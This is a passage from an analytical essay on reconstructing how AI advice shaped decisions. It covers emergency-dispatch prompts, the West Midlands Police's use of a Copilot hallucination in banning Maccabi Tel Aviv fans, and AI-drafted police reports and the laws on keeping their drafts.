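Reviewers have the same problem. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) asked one group whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding, and 24% said it should. Another group learned that the city had not taken the precaution and that a flood had followed. In this group, 57% found the city negligent, and a warning about hindsight made no significant difference.

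Outcome bias, which is slightly different, means judging a decision by how things turned out, even when the outcome reveals nothing new about what the person knew. In *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) gave 112 anaesthetists accounts of real cases that had gone wrong. Some read that the patient suffered temporary harm, and others read the same account with permanent harm. When the researchers changed the harm from temporary to permanent, the proportion of ratings that called the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points. These reviewers were experts in the field, like those an inquest would ask.

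AI advice adds to the evidence that both biases can distort. After a death, it seems obvious that the dispatcher should have rejected a wrong prompt or acted on a correct alert. A coroner reviewing the 22 missed arrests in Copenhagen would see that each had a correct alert on the screen, but the dispatchers saw those alerts among a much larger number of false ones.

One remedy is to keep the outcome from the expert for as long as possible. The service could send an outside reviewer 20 recordings, including the fatal call, each stopping just before the dispatcher decided. Only some would include the prompt. The reviewer would write down what a competent dispatcher should do on each call before learning how any of them ended. This costs very little, though it won't remove the bias completely because reviewers may guess which call led to the inquest.

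### Evidence that doesn't depend on memory

The most direct evidence of influence is a judgement that the responder recorded before the advice appeared. Suppose the dispatch software had stored the priority "ambulance, routine", which the dispatcher entered at 02:14:05, five seconds before the prompt. The record would then show that the plan changed between 02:14:05 and 02:14:32. The call recording covers the same 27 seconds, and if the caller had said nothing new in that time, the prompt would be by far the most likely cause of the change.

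Where the judgement is a number, psychologists measure the effect as the "weight of advice":

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

A dispatcher first rates a call's suitability for the nurse line at 0.4, then sees a score of 0.8 and settles on 0.7. They moved 0.3 of the 0.4 between their first rating and the score, so the weight they gave the advice is 0.3 ÷ 0.4, or 0.75. A weight of 0 means they kept their first rating, and 1 means they adopted the advice entirely.

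A judgement that stayed the same after the advice is harder to interpret. The advice may have had no influence, or it may have reassured the dispatcher, who then stopped asking questions early. If the fictional dispatcher had already chosen the nurse line, the prompt could still have stopped them from asking the question that would have changed their mind.

Recording a judgement first also takes time, and holding back a cardiac arrest alert until the dispatcher had typed an opinion would be indefensible. For urgent alerts, the software should keep whatever priority the dispatcher has already entered, with the time. For a prompt about the nurse line, it is reasonable to ask for a single key press beforehand.

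The time between an alert and a dispatcher's decision is usually weak evidence that the alert shaped the decision. In the Copenhagen trial, dispatchers who saw the alert recognised the arrest an average of 20 seconds later. Dispatchers whose alert was hidden recognised it an average of 22 seconds after the alert would have appeared. Both groups were listening to the same sort of call as the model, and they reached the same conclusion a little later. An investigator who had only the calls with visible alerts could mistake the 20 seconds for a reaction time. The 22 seconds between the prompt and the click in the fictional call are equally weak evidence that the prompt led to the click.

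The order of events can be decisive, however. If reliable clocks show that the dispatcher had committed to a decision before the prompt appeared, the prompt didn't cause it. A click half a second after the prompt is good evidence that the dispatcher didn't stop to reconsider the call.

The recording can provide further evidence. According to Amann and colleagues, dispatchers in Copenhagen were instructed to respond to an alert by asking again whether the patient was conscious and breathing. A dispatcher who was taking down the address and suddenly returned to the patient's breathing had very probably noticed the alert. In the fictional call, the dispatcher asked nothing further. That could mean the dispatcher readily accepted the prompt, but it could also mean they had already made up their mind.

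Override rates, which measure how often a responder acts against the system's advice, are easy to calculate but also easy to misread. Suppose the fictional dispatcher received 400 prompts in a year and overrode 12 of them, or 3%. The dispatcher may have accepted nearly everything without thinking, or nearly all the prompts may have been right. To find out which, the service has to review a sample of the calls and identify the wrong prompts. If 40 were wrong and the dispatcher overrode only four of those, the dispatcher was poor at catching the system's errors. If all 12 overrides were of wrong prompts, the dispatcher did somewhat better but still missed most of the errors.

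Even a carefully measured override rate only describes usual behaviour. It can support the claim that the dispatcher followed the prompt on the night in question, but can't prove it. The rate also has to come from calls of similar difficulty, since dispatchers who accept automatic assignments on simple events may well reject them on complex ones. A low rate may have causes other than trust, such as fear of being blamed for overriding.

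Comparing similar calls with and without the prompt comes closest to answering the coroner's question, and the fictional service accidentally created the conditions for it when it lowered the threshold from 0.85 to 0.75. Calls that scored between those two figures produced no prompt before the change and a prompt after it. Suppose an analyst finds 300 such calls from each period:

| Calls scoring from 0.75 to 0.85 | Sent to nurse line |
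|---|---|
| Before the change, no prompt | 60 of 300 (20%) |
| After the change, prompt shown | 180 of 300 (60%) |

If the two sets of calls are otherwise alike, at most about 60 of the 180 referrals would have happened without the prompt. At least 120 happened because of it, so the chance that the prompt made the difference in a referral picked at random from this group is at least two-thirds.

The comparison is weakest in its assumption that the two periods were otherwise alike. Managers who wanted to spare ambulances may also have told dispatchers in the same week to use the nurse line more. The analyst can check this by looking at calls that scored just under 0.75, which produced no prompt in either period. If referrals rose among those calls too, the instruction explains part of the increase, and the analyst should lower the estimate.

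A figure for 300 calls also doesn't settle what happened on one of them. Judges have rightly been wary of deciding an individual case on group statistics alone, because the fatal call could be one of the referrals that would have happened anyway. The two-thirds figure is best treated as a starting point. The dispatcher's note about being ready to send an ambulance would raise it, and a nurse-line code entered before 02:14:10 would lower it almost to zero.

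Instead of waiting for an accidental experiment, a service could hide a small, random share of prompts, much as the Copenhagen researchers hid alerts. This would be hard to justify for an alert that had been shown to save lives, but much easier for a prompt that steers patients away from an ambulance, because a dispatcher who doesn't see that prompt just follows the ordinary procedure.

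## How West Midlands Police accounted for a decision that drew on AI errors

In October 2025, West Midlands Police advised against admitting fans of Maccabi Tel Aviv, an Israeli football club, to a match at Aston Villa's ground in Birmingham. The force relied partly on false information from Microsoft Copilot, a general-purpose AI assistant. When MPs asked about one of the errors, the force gave two other explanations before naming Copilot.

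Time pressure explains little of what went wrong, because the commanders were planning an event and had far more time than an emergency allows. Nearly six weeks passed between the Copilot search that produced that error and the decision, compared with 22 seconds for the dispatcher in the fictional call.

Sir Andy Cooke, then the chief inspector of constabulary, gave the most detailed chronology in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (2026). He drew on about 200 documents, 20 interviews and recordings of the main meetings. His letter to the Home Secretary gave preliminary views and did not examine the conduct of individual officers.

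### From the fixture to the ban

Aston Villa were due to play Maccabi in the Europa League on 6 November 2025, and the police expected trouble from the start. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by the MPs who scrutinise the Home Office, describes intelligence from early September that some local people were being urged to "arm themselves". The force also remembered the serious disorder when Legia Warsaw fans visited in 2023. Even so, it planned to host the Maccabi fans.

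On 5 September the force's intelligence manager used Copilot to find out when Maccabi had last played in Britain. Copilot returned a match against West Ham United that never took place. Guildford (2026), a letter to the committee from Craig Guildford, then the chief constable, describes how this result entered the force's planning. The silver commander, who was responsible for tactics, received it by email that day and noted it in the plan. On 17 September the intelligence manager included it in a briefing to the first "gold" meeting, where senior officers set the strategy.

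The plan changed after 1 October, when a chief inspector held a video call with the Dutch commanders who had policed Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam in November 2024. There had been significant disorder around that match. The chief inspector told colleagues that the Dutch police held organised Maccabi fans responsible for attacks on local Muslims, an account that the Dutch police later disputed. In a peer review, the UK Football Policing Unit called the information from Amsterdam the "tipping point".

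Birmingham City Council's safety advisory group, which advises on the ground's safety certificate, met on 7 October. The silver commander briefed it about Amsterdam and the likely protests. Cooke found this briefing materially accurate, apart from another officer's remark about how many Palestinian flags fans had burned. The police already preferred to have no away fans, and on 9 October the group's chair asked them for a "slightly more clear rationale".

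The gold commander replied by letter on 10 October, stating that "people were thrown into the river" in Amsterdam and that the disorder had been organised and aimed at Muslim communities. The committee later learned that some of the letter's questionable information came from an AI search.

On 16 October other police representatives briefed the group again, without repeating the letter's inaccuracies. The group decided that Maccabi's fans should get no tickets, and its chair wrote to Aston Villa with that advice the same day.

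### A report written after the decision

The Prime Minister publicly called the decision wrong that day, and the government began looking for ways to let the fans attend. The group arranged to reconsider the matter on 24 October. Its chair asked the police to set out in writing the information and intelligence behind their risk assessment.

The group first saw a reference to the West Ham match in the silver commander's report, dated 23 October. The report also made several claims about Amsterdam, which Cooke compared with official Dutch reports and with what the Dutch commanders told his inspectors.

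| Claim in the police report | What Cooke found |
|---|---|
| Maccabi last played in Britain on 9 November 2023, against West Ham | There was no such match |
| The Dutch police deployed 5,000 officers over several days | No evidence supports this; the Dutch commanders said 1,200 |
| Between 500 and 600 Maccabi fans targeted Muslim communities | Some fans targeted individuals, but there was no significant disorder outside the city centre, and most Muslim neighbourhoods are elsewhere |
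| These fans threw members of the public into the river | One Maccabi fan ended up in a canal, apparently thrown in by members of a pro-Palestinian group |
| They seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | One official report mentions an assault on one driver |
| More than 200 of the travelling fans had links to the Israeli army | The police had merged several sources and stated the result as fact |
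| Several officers were injured | One officer suffered hearing loss |

People can make mistakes like these without AI. Guildford told MPs that the figure of 5,000 was the silver commander's "professional assumption" about the total over several days. Lord Mann, the government's adviser on antisemitism, suspected that the police got their figure for the number of fans involved by adding about 400 Israelis in a casino to a separate group of 50 to 70. The Home Affairs Committee describes the report's false claims about the fans as partly AI-generated, but does not say which came from Copilot.

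The report contained substantially more material than the police had given the group in the oral briefings. The new material might have justified keeping the ban, but it couldn't explain why the group had imposed it eight days earlier. It may also have made little practical difference. The committee's chair, Dame Karen Bradley, told the Commons that Maccabi did not take up its tickets (Hansard, *Home Affairs Committee*, 2026).

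### Three explanations for one match

On 1 December 2025, Lord Mann drew the committee's attention to the invented match. In the transcript published by UK Parliament, he points out that West Ham had played the Greek club Olympiacos on the supposed date of the match. He said that if Maccabi's fans had visited London two years earlier, he would have expected West Midlands Police to ask the Metropolitan Police how the fans had behaved.

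Guildford accepted that the match was an error and said he had been told the error came from "social media scraping". An MP asked whether the force had done an AI search, and he replied, "not at all". He added that the error had "no material impact" on the report. When asked why nobody had telephoned the Metropolitan Police, he said he believed it was because that information was irrelevant.

He gave a different explanation at the next hearing, on 6 January 2026. According to the Home Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), he said an officer had found nothing in the national football intelligence system and had then searched Google. "We do not use AI," he told the MPs. Bradley asked whether he meant Google's AI function, and he said he had been told it was just a Google search. The assistant chief constable, who had taken over as gold commander on 17 October, also said the force had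 not used AI.

But someone else in the force told Cooke's inspectors clearly that the match came from a Copilot search and called it "an AI hallucination". According to Guildford's letter, he discovered this on Friday 9 January. He wrote to the committee on 12 January to correct his evidence, and three days later he gave it the dates of the search and the briefings. The force's football officer had also done a Google search, so the second explanation was incomplete rather than invented.

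The committee concluded that Guildford had not intentionally misled it, because nobody had told him about Copilot before he gave evidence on 6 January. But it understood that staff had disclosed the use of AI within the force by then. MPs had asked him about AI five weeks earlier, and the committee criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity" in not finding out.

That criticism seems fair. The silver commander had received the search result by email on 5 September, so tracing the claim back would have led to the person who ran the search. If the force's leaders had not yet traced it, Guildford could have told the committee that he didn't know how the error had arisen. A chief officer who repeats a subordinate's explanation may be sincere, but the committee still needs to know who checked it and how.

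The mistake contributed to the chief constable's departure. On 14 January the Home Secretary said she no longer had confidence in him, UnHerd (2026) reported, and he retired within five days.

### What the AI material could have influenced

Cooke warned that media reports sometimes conflated different parts of the evidence. Judging how far Copilot influenced the ban requires separating what the police knew before 16 October from what the advisory group knew.

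| Material | When the police had it | When the group received it | How it could have affected the decision of 16 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| The West Ham match | 5 September | For the meeting on 24 October | Only through the commanders' recommendation |
| AI-sourced claims in the gold commander's letter | By 10 October | 10 October, through its chair | Through the recommendation or the letter itself |
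| False claims that first appeared in the written report | Uncertain | For the meeting on 24 October | Only through the recommendation, if the commanders already believed them |

The group could not have relied on the West Ham match when it first decided, because nobody had mentioned the match to the group. The commanders might have relied on it, however. Cooke wrote that the inaccuracies would have been "in the gold and silver commanders' minds" when they settled on their recommendation, and Guildford later confirmed in a letter that the match was already in the silver commander's plan.

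The match probably did little to persuade them, though. The passage of the report that Lord Mann read to the committee gave the opponent, the date and the competition but did not allege any disorder. A recent visit to London with no known trouble would, if anything, have been a mild argument for letting the fans come. Bradley told the Commons that the police had cited the match as one of the reasons for the ban, which seems to overstate its role.

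The nonexistent West Ham match may have done more harm by hiding a gap in the research. Lord Mann told MPs that Maccabi's last real match in Britain was against Chelsea, and that he had been there along with about 3,000 Maccabi fans. A call to the Metropolitan Police about West Ham would have exposed the error and might have led to useful information about the Chelsea match.

The date of the search also helps the police answer a more serious accusation. Several MPs suspected that officers had looked for evidence to support a ban they had already chosen. The assistant chief constable pointed out that the search result went to the first gold meeting, when the force still expected to host the fans. That is a good answer about the West Ham match, but it also means that the error stayed in the planning for weeks without anybody checking it.

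The claims about Amsterdam matter much more, because the disorder there changed the commanders' minds. Their origin is harder to establish. On 1 December Guildford attributed the claim about people being thrown into the river to the Dutch commanders. The committee lists the same claim among the questionable statements in the 10 October letter, some of which came from an AI search. The chief inspector may have misunderstood the Dutch commanders, Copilot may have supplied the claim, or both may have happened and each appeared to confirm the other.

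The committee doesn't give a date for the Copilot query about Amsterdam. If somebody ran it before 7 October, it could have helped form the police's preference for a ban, but if they ran it later, it could only have strengthened a preference the police already had.

I think the police would probably have recommended the ban without Copilot. They had the chief inspector's account of the Dutch call, intelligence about threats from local people and the memory of the Legia Warsaw match. This can't be tested the way the Copenhagen researchers tested their alerts, because there was only one decision and no comparison group.

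### What investigators could not recover

Four failures made it harder to reconstruct the decision:

- Nobody recorded the video call with the Dutch commanders.
- The chief inspector took handwritten notes during the call but did not keep them after turning them into an email.
- Staff used Copilot before the force had authorised it, and did not at first tell the chief constable.
- Some of the material in the written report bypassed the force's dedicated intelligence structure, and the commander responsible for intelligence took no part in preparing the report.

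Because of the first two, Cooke could not establish exactly what the Dutch police had said, which a recording would have shown. The force recorded them as saying that about 2,000 officers were at the Amsterdam match. The Dutch commanders told Cooke's inspectors that they had deployed 1,200, and that they had mentioned 5,000 only in connection with an Israeli national team match in Paris.

The assistant chief constable told MPs that the call was informal and unrecorded to encourage candour. Candour is a reasonable concern, but the chief inspector could have sent the Dutch commanders a short summary afterwards and asked them to correct it. They would probably have noticed the error in a claim that Maccabi fans had thrown people into the river, because the person in the canal was a Maccabi fan.

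The email could not fully replace the notes. The chief inspector wrote it on 9 October, eight days after the call and on the same day that the advisory group's chair asked for a clearer rationale. The timing may be a coincidence, but the original notes would have shown what he understood before anyone asked the police to strengthen their case. Cooke also found a wider problem with records, as officers had documented several important matters long after the event.

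The undisclosed use of Copilot affected the investigation differently, because reviewers are unlikely to request a tool's records when the force's leaders deny using it. Neither Cooke's letter nor the committee's report reproduces the queries or Copilot's full answers. Without them, an outside reader can't tell whether Copilot's answer about the West Ham match was hedged, whether it cited a source, or whether somebody removed a warning when copying the answer into an email.

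The failure to use the normal intelligence checks is serious, but those checks might not have caught the West Ham match, because the force's intelligence manager had found it and briefed senior officers on it. Sending material through an intelligence unit helps only if somebody there verifies it.

Staff changes weakened the oral evidence. The assistant chief constable became gold commander the day after the ban and had not attended the earlier meetings, so he often had to tell MPs what he understood others to have said. He did not see the chair's request for a clearer rationale until November or December.

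The recordings that did exist supported the police on one point. The minutes of the 7 October meeting did not mention the information from Amsterdam, and one MP said it was "not credible" that officers had discussed it at the meeting. When the committee obtained the council's recording, it accepted that the officers had done so.

### Confirmation bias

Cooke did not treat AI as the main cause. He concluded that confirmation bias had influenced the content of the police assessments and how strongly officers presented them. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that fits an existing belief and accept it too easily. The committee agreed with him and added that the force had failed to do "even basic due diligence".

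The pattern of errors supports that finding. Almost every false claim about Amsterdam made the Maccabi fans look more dangerous, whereas random mistakes would sometimes have made them look less dangerous. The police also consulted only their Dutch counterparts, although Maccabi had played more recently in other European countries.

The force heard from too few people who might have disagreed. It spoke to the Community Security Trust, a Jewish charity, but did not consult representatives of Birmingham's Jewish community until after it had recommended the ban. It also failed to tell the advisory group about intelligence that local people might arm themselves. The group therefore heard much more about the danger Maccabi fans posed than about the danger they faced.

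Neither Cooke nor the committee found evidence that antisemitism had motivated the police. The committee could not rule out political influence on the advisory group, whose members included councillors who had campaigned against the match. It also criticised the group for not challenging the police evidence, much of which the group could have checked against public accounts of what happened in Amsterdam.

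Banning Copilot alone would have left most of these problems in place. An officer who already believed that the fans were unusually violent could have accepted a false newspaper story just as readily. But AI does make this kind of mistake easier. Copilot named an opponent for a match that never happened, and an answer that specific can look as though somebody has already checked it.

The answer also gained authority as it moved through the force. It started as a search result, then appeared in an email, a tactical plan, a briefing and finally a formal report to the council. A reader who found it in several of these documents might have thought that several sources agreed, but all the documents relied on the same Copilot search.

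A plain note of the source, which a decision log should contain anyway, would have reduced that risk. The entry in the silver commander's plan could have read:

> The last match in Britain was against West Ham, according to a Copilot search by the intelligence manager on 5 September. No one has checked this against fixture lists or with the Metropolitan Police.

Anyone at the gold meeting who read that note could have asked for a check, and the later written report should have included the same note until someone had checked. With that wording, Guildford could also have answered correctly when MPs first asked him about the match.

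### The conduct investigation

On 19 January 2026, West Midlands Police referred a senior officer and a staff member over the use of AI to the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), which investigates serious complaints and allegations about police in England and Wales. The IOPC opened its own investigation the same day. IOPC (2026) said it would examine how officers obtained their information, what checks were in place and how well individuals kept records.

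In an update on 26 August, IOPC (2026) announced that it had notified five people that they were under investigation. It saw an indication that three of them may have committed gross misconduct:

- Guildford may have failed to ensure proper scrutiny of the written report.
- A senior officer who played a lead role in compiling the report allegedly failed to ensure that it was accurate, and may have presented some information without impartiality. The IOPC is also examining how this officer handled sensitive intelligence.
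- A staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and then did nothing to help keep it out of briefings.

The other two are senior officers under investigation for possible misconduct, a less serious category. The allegations against them concern oversight of the operation or the report, and unbalanced references to Maccabi's supporters.

These are allegations, and the IOPC stressed that a notice does not necessarily lead to disciplinary proceedings. The IOPC will decide at the end of the investigation whether anyone has a case to answer. It does not appear to have announced an outcome by early December 2026.

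The investigation will need to be careful about dates. The August update describes the briefing presented on 24 October as having "underpinned the decision to ban Maccabi fans", but Cooke's chronology shows that the group had already made that decision on 16 October. Someone whose only mistake was putting a false claim in the later report could have helped keep the ban in place, but not caused the original decision.

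## Incident reports drafted by AI

West Midlands officers wrote their own report but included errors made by AI. With report-drafting software, a language model writes the first version, so a reviewing body may not know which sentences the officer wrote.

Ferguson (2025) points out in *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports* that a police report is often the only official record of an incident. American courts and lawyers rely on it in decisions about pretrial detention, plea bargains and trial strategy. WXYZ's *Police departments are turning to AI for help writing up their reports* (September 2026) described a small but growing number of Michigan departments using AI to help write these reports.

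### From the microphone to the file

The best-known product is Draft One, made by Axon, the world's largest producer of police body cameras. It uses the camera's audio but not the video. The officer can request a draft five minutes after the recording stops. The officer first enters the type of incident, the seriousness of any charge and whether there was an arrest, and chooses the draft's length. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) also describes a screen where the officer can type or dictate further details. The model then writes the narrative, by default in the first person as the officer.

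| Step | What can enter | What can vanish |
|---|---|---|
| Audio | Background voices, such as a television | Anything that nobody spoke aloud |
| Transcript | Misheard words and repeated phrases | Speech drowned out by shouting or traffic |
| Model draft | Invented details, or a firmer meaning than the speaker intended | Hesitation, swearing and a speaker's own wording |
| Human edit | The officer's own mistakes | True details that the officer doesn't remember or finds awkward |
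| Signature | A claim to remember everything in the report | The difference between what the officer remembered and what they read |
| Filing | The same error, copied into other documents | The first draft and the officer's dictated notes |

Relying on audio loses the most information. If a man silently reaches into his jacket and an officer silently draws a weapon, the transcript contains neither action. Axon advises officers to describe aloud what they see and do, which helps. But if an officer says "he's reaching for something", the claim enters the transcript whether or not it is true, and the model can't check it because it doesn't process the video.

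Transcription is least reliable in the incidents that reviewing bodies are most likely to examine. *Towards AI-Driven Policing* (2025) tested the speech model Whisper on police footage and found that it transcribed routine traffic stops well but was less accurate in chaotic scenes, where it repeated phrases or missed key details. Some errors are easy to spot. Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* (2026) mentions a report from Heber City, Utah, that said an officer had turned into a frog, because the microphone had picked up a Disney film playing in the background.

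Invented details are more dangerous when they are plausible. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (2026) gives the example of a witness statement that described "a woman of average height", although nobody had described her in the interview. Finding such an error depends partly on what the people who were there remember.

The model can also make an account smoother than the original. *An Evaluation of the Pilot Application of Artificial Intelligence* (Walley and Glasspoole-Bird, 2025) studied a tool that Hertfordshire police in England used to draft statements from video interviews with victims of domestic abuse. A statement should be in the witness's own words, but the tool wrote in a mainly academic style, with words that witnesses wouldn't normally use. It also left things out and invented small details. It helped officers who struggled with writing, but experienced officers wrote better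 statements without it. The evaluation covered only the first version of the tool, which the developers have since completely revised.

Draft One includes some checks on the officer's editing. It leaves bracketed gaps where the audio lacked information, and officers can't submit the report until they have dealt with them. Departments can also choose to plant absurd errors in the draft, such as a spy ring of trained squirrels, or to require changes to between 10% and 40% of the words. These optional settings are weak tests of accuracy, because an officer can spot absurd errors while skimming and moved words count as changed.

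Finally, the officer signs a declaration that the report is accurate. In Axon's standard wording, the report is "an accurate representation of my recollection", which can be untrue even when every fact is right. The Associated Press (2024) reported that an Oklahoma City police sergeant's AI draft included the colour of a suspect's car. Another officer had mentioned the colour on the recording, but the sergeant didn't remember hearing it.

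### What remains of the first draft

Until late 2025, Axon's Draft One kept no copy of what the model had written. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, investigated the product in July 2025 using public records and Axon's manuals. It found that the draft was lost once an officer pasted the text into another records system and closed the window. An Axon product manager had told a panel that this was "by design", because the company did not want to "create more disclosure headaches for our customers".

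Some departments couldn't identify which reports were written with AI. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they had no way to list them. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 from about four months, but only because each contained a disclosure that staff could search for.

Axon replied in a statement to Ars Technica (*Cops' favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used*) that the product mirrors existing practice, in which police save only the final, approved report. It added that an officer must edit, review and approve every report and remains fully responsible for it.

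The comparison with existing practice is weak because a Draft One report mixes the software's writing with the officer's, and nobody can reliably tell them apart without the first draft. An officer who deletes a sentence in a word processor is correcting only their own work. With Draft One, an officer accused of lying could blame the software, and an honest officer might be unable to prove that the software made the error. EFF opposes all police use of AI to write reports, which is a reason for some caution about its wider conclusions, but Axon's own manager confirmed the central finding.

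Axon has since added a feature, announced for December 2025, that lets US departments keep the original draft. The May 2026 guide explains the settings. The feature is off by default. It saves the draft as it stood before the officer began editing, but none of the versions between that draft and the final report.

Even a saved draft won't always show which details came from the officer. Draft One blends the details an officer types or dictates into the narrative without storing them separately, and the audit trail shows only that the officer supplied some. If a man "clenched his fists" in the draft but nobody mentioned fists on the recording, the officer may have added that detail or the model may have invented it. Keeping the officer's notes would show which happened.

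### What the law requires

California has the stricter of the two main state laws. State of California's *California SB 524* has been in force since 1 January 2026 as section 13663 of the Penal Code, and the codified text was still current in late August. For any official police report that AI wrote fully or partly, it requires:

- a prominent statement that AI helped to write the report, and the name of every AI program used
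- the officer's signature, verifying that they reviewed the report and that its facts are true
- the first AI draft, kept for as long as the official report
- an audit trail, kept for the same period, that identifies the person who used the AI and any footage it worked from

A California department that uses Draft One therefore has to switch on draft retention. If it keeps reports longer than footage, it would also break the law by using the setting that deletes drafts along with the footage they came from.

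The California law also provides that a draft is not an officer's statement, so officers don't have to answer for the model's words as their own. A defence lawyer can still ask why the officer kept or removed a particular sentence. The law doesn't require departments to keep the transcript, the officer's added details or the model version, so an expert may be unable to reconstruct how the software produced an error.

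Utah acted earlier than California but requires less. Its S.B. 180, in force since May 2025, requires reports that contain AI-generated text to carry a disclaimer, and officers to certify that they have checked them for accuracy. It doesn't require anyone to keep the first draft, which in California may let a reader find out what the AI wrote.

Legal duties matter because departments don't always disclose AI use voluntarily. According to AM 920 The Answer's *Concerns about AI-written police reports spur states to regulate the emerging practice*, police in Lafayette and in Fort Collins, Colorado, deliberately turned off the software's default disclosures. Prosecutors can also impose their own rules. EFF reports that prosecutors in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, have refused to accept any police narrative written with AI assistance.

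England and Wales have relied on instructions to forces instead of a specific law. Police Professional's *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI* (2026) reported in August that forces had been told to pause some uses of generative AI in criminal justice work, including preparing court statements. By then, a Derbyshire detective was under criminal investigation over allegations of using a chatbot to produce case paperwork intended to influence charging decisions, and several rape convictions were under review.

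### Whether the drafts save time or improve reports

The main attraction of these tools is speed, and Axon's publicity quoted an officer who reported spending 82% less time on reports. In *No Man's Hand*, Adams, Barter and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 42 patrol officers in Manchester, New Hampshire, to use Draft One and 43 to write as usual, then measured the time between opening and submitting 755 reports. The software made no significant difference to that time. The trial was large enough to have a good chance of detecting a ten-minute saving on reports that had previously taken about 55 minutes, so an 82% cut would have been obvious. A wider analysis of 6,084 reports over a year also found no saving.

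Adams warned KQED that this was "one agency, about one outcome at one point in time". But there is similar evidence from elsewhere. Police in Anchorage, Alaska, dropped Draft One after a three-month trial because reviewing the drafts used up time the software had saved, EFF reported. In Hertfordshire, the drafting tool added 18.5 minutes per incident, according to figures the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) quotes from Adams.

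To test whether AI made reports worse, Adams and colleagues gave 80 reports from the randomised trial to 92 police supervisors, who had spent an average of almost 22 years approving reports. The supervisors didn't know that 20 of the 80 were written with AI, and when asked to identify those 20, they did no better than chance.

The supervisors found no overall difference in quality but rated the AI reports lower on accuracy. The drop would move a typical report from the 50th percentile to about the 36th, though the result was only modestly significant (p = 0.038). The ratings measure how accurate the reports seemed to experienced readers, not how many false statements they contained. More worryingly, although the supervisors also rated the AI reports as less complete, they approved about 22% of reports at the first attempt in both groups. A service therefore can't rely on a supervisor's approval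 to catch details missing from the audio.

None of these results shows how many of the model's errors remain after an officer has edited and signed a real report. Researchers could measure this using California's retained drafts. They could take a few hundred incidents, check each first draft against the video, mark every false statement, and count how many remain in the final report.

### Reading the draft before remembering

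An officer who misses an error may also remember it later as true. People combine what they experienced with what they read afterwards and lose track of which detail came from where. Psychologists call this the misinformation effect, and it is a particular problem here because the officer is supposed to check the draft against memory.

In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) had 432 participants read an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident. A day later, the participants read an AI-generated police report that was either accurate or contained false details. The false details impaired their memory of the incident and changed how they judged it, especially if they identified strongly with the police.

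Searching for errors and watching body-camera footage both reduced the damage. In the journal article, the researchers describe these safeguards as largely effective, but in a conference abstract, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (2026), they call the protection "partial". The participants had only read about the incident. An officer who was there may have a stronger memory of it, but may also have been frightened, and may read the draft at the end of a long shift.

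A simple remedy is for the officer to write a short account before seeing any draft. The civil rights group Upturn proposed something similar for body-camera footage in *The Illusion of Accuracy*. Under its two-step process, called "clean reporting", officers write an initial report from memory, then watch the footage and add to it. With AI, the order could be personal account, then draft, then a check against the footage. A fictional account might read:

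> I wrote this at 22:40, before I opened the draft. He put his right hand inside his jacket. I thought he had a weapon and I pushed him against the wall. Neither of us spoke. I don't remember what he said before that.

Writing this note takes a minute or two and records things the audio can't supply, including what the officer believed when using force, which a court will want to know. Draft One's five-minute wait leaves enough time for it. The software's notes box is the wrong place to write it because the box appears beside suggestions drawn from the transcript, and the software doesn't store what the officer enters.

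Some officers would object. Anderson et al. (2025) note that officers who want to watch their footage before writing fear that inconsistencies will damage their credibility. That fear is understandable, so reviewing bodies would need to accept that honest memories often differ from recordings. A written account gives the reviewing body an earlier version to compare with the testimony, but it can't stop the draft from changing the officer's memory later. Spearing and colleagues didn't test this remedy, but there is already a good case for using it after arrests, injuries and uses of force. It is probably not worth the time for minor reports, such as a stolen bicycle.

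### Seattle's paramedics keep their notes

The Seattle Fire Department will test an arrangement close to this one in a pilot of Corti Assistant, due to start in August 2026 and run for at least six months. The pilot is separate from the AI prompts on the city's 911 calls. The supplier, Corti, also developed the cardiac arrest alerts in the Copenhagen trial.

Seattle Fire Department's *2026 Privacy Impact Assessment*, dated 31 August 2026, describes how paramedics and emergency medical technicians use AI to help complete patient records. They still take handwritten notes, which remain the "source of truth". An app on a city phone or tablet transcribes their conversation with the patient, and they check the transcript against their notes and correct it. A language model then extracts a predetermined set of medical details from the transcript, such as blood pressure and medicines, and links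 each one to the passage it came from. The crew checks these details too, then copies them by hand into the patient's official record.

This is a safer design than asking a model for a complete first-person story, because a set list gives the model less room to invent and the links make checking quicker. The app should also improve the times in the record, because crews can't write down a pulse reading while they are taking it. But the assessment also describes the app as a way to validate the handwritten notes, and it gives no rule for when the two disagree. If the notes give a dose as 15 milligrams and the transcript gives 50, the crew needs to find out which is right before copying either. The official record locks afterwards, so staff can add a correction but can't normally delete the mistake.

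The handwritten notes will also protect the record only if crews keep writing them properly. The app is meant partly to let crews concentrate on the patient, and a busy crew that trusts it may write less. The department could check this during the pilot by comparing the notes from calls with and without the app.

The retention rules need more work. The assessment provides for automatic deletion on a schedule set by the city and the department, but doesn't specify the number of days. One passage says that Corti deletes all data after processing, while another says that the city stores the original transcript and the handwritten notes under its own requirements. The assessment also rules out recording during the pilot, so there may be no audio to settle a dispute over a misheard dose. The city should set a retention period long enough for a complaint or a death investigation to begin, and apply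 it to the notes, the original transcript and the corrected transcript.

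## What the people affected are told

The Seattle Fire Department says paramedics in the city's note-taking pilot tell patients about the app before starting it and leave it off if a patient objects. Seattle's 911 callers don't get that choice. Since December 2023, other software from the same supplier, Corti, has listened to their medical calls and prompted dispatchers to send some callers to a nurse line, but nobody told callers about it for more than two years.

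A family that doesn't know software was involved can't ask why it gave the advice it did. They will ask about the dispatcher's reasons instead, and may get an answer that is truthful but incomplete.

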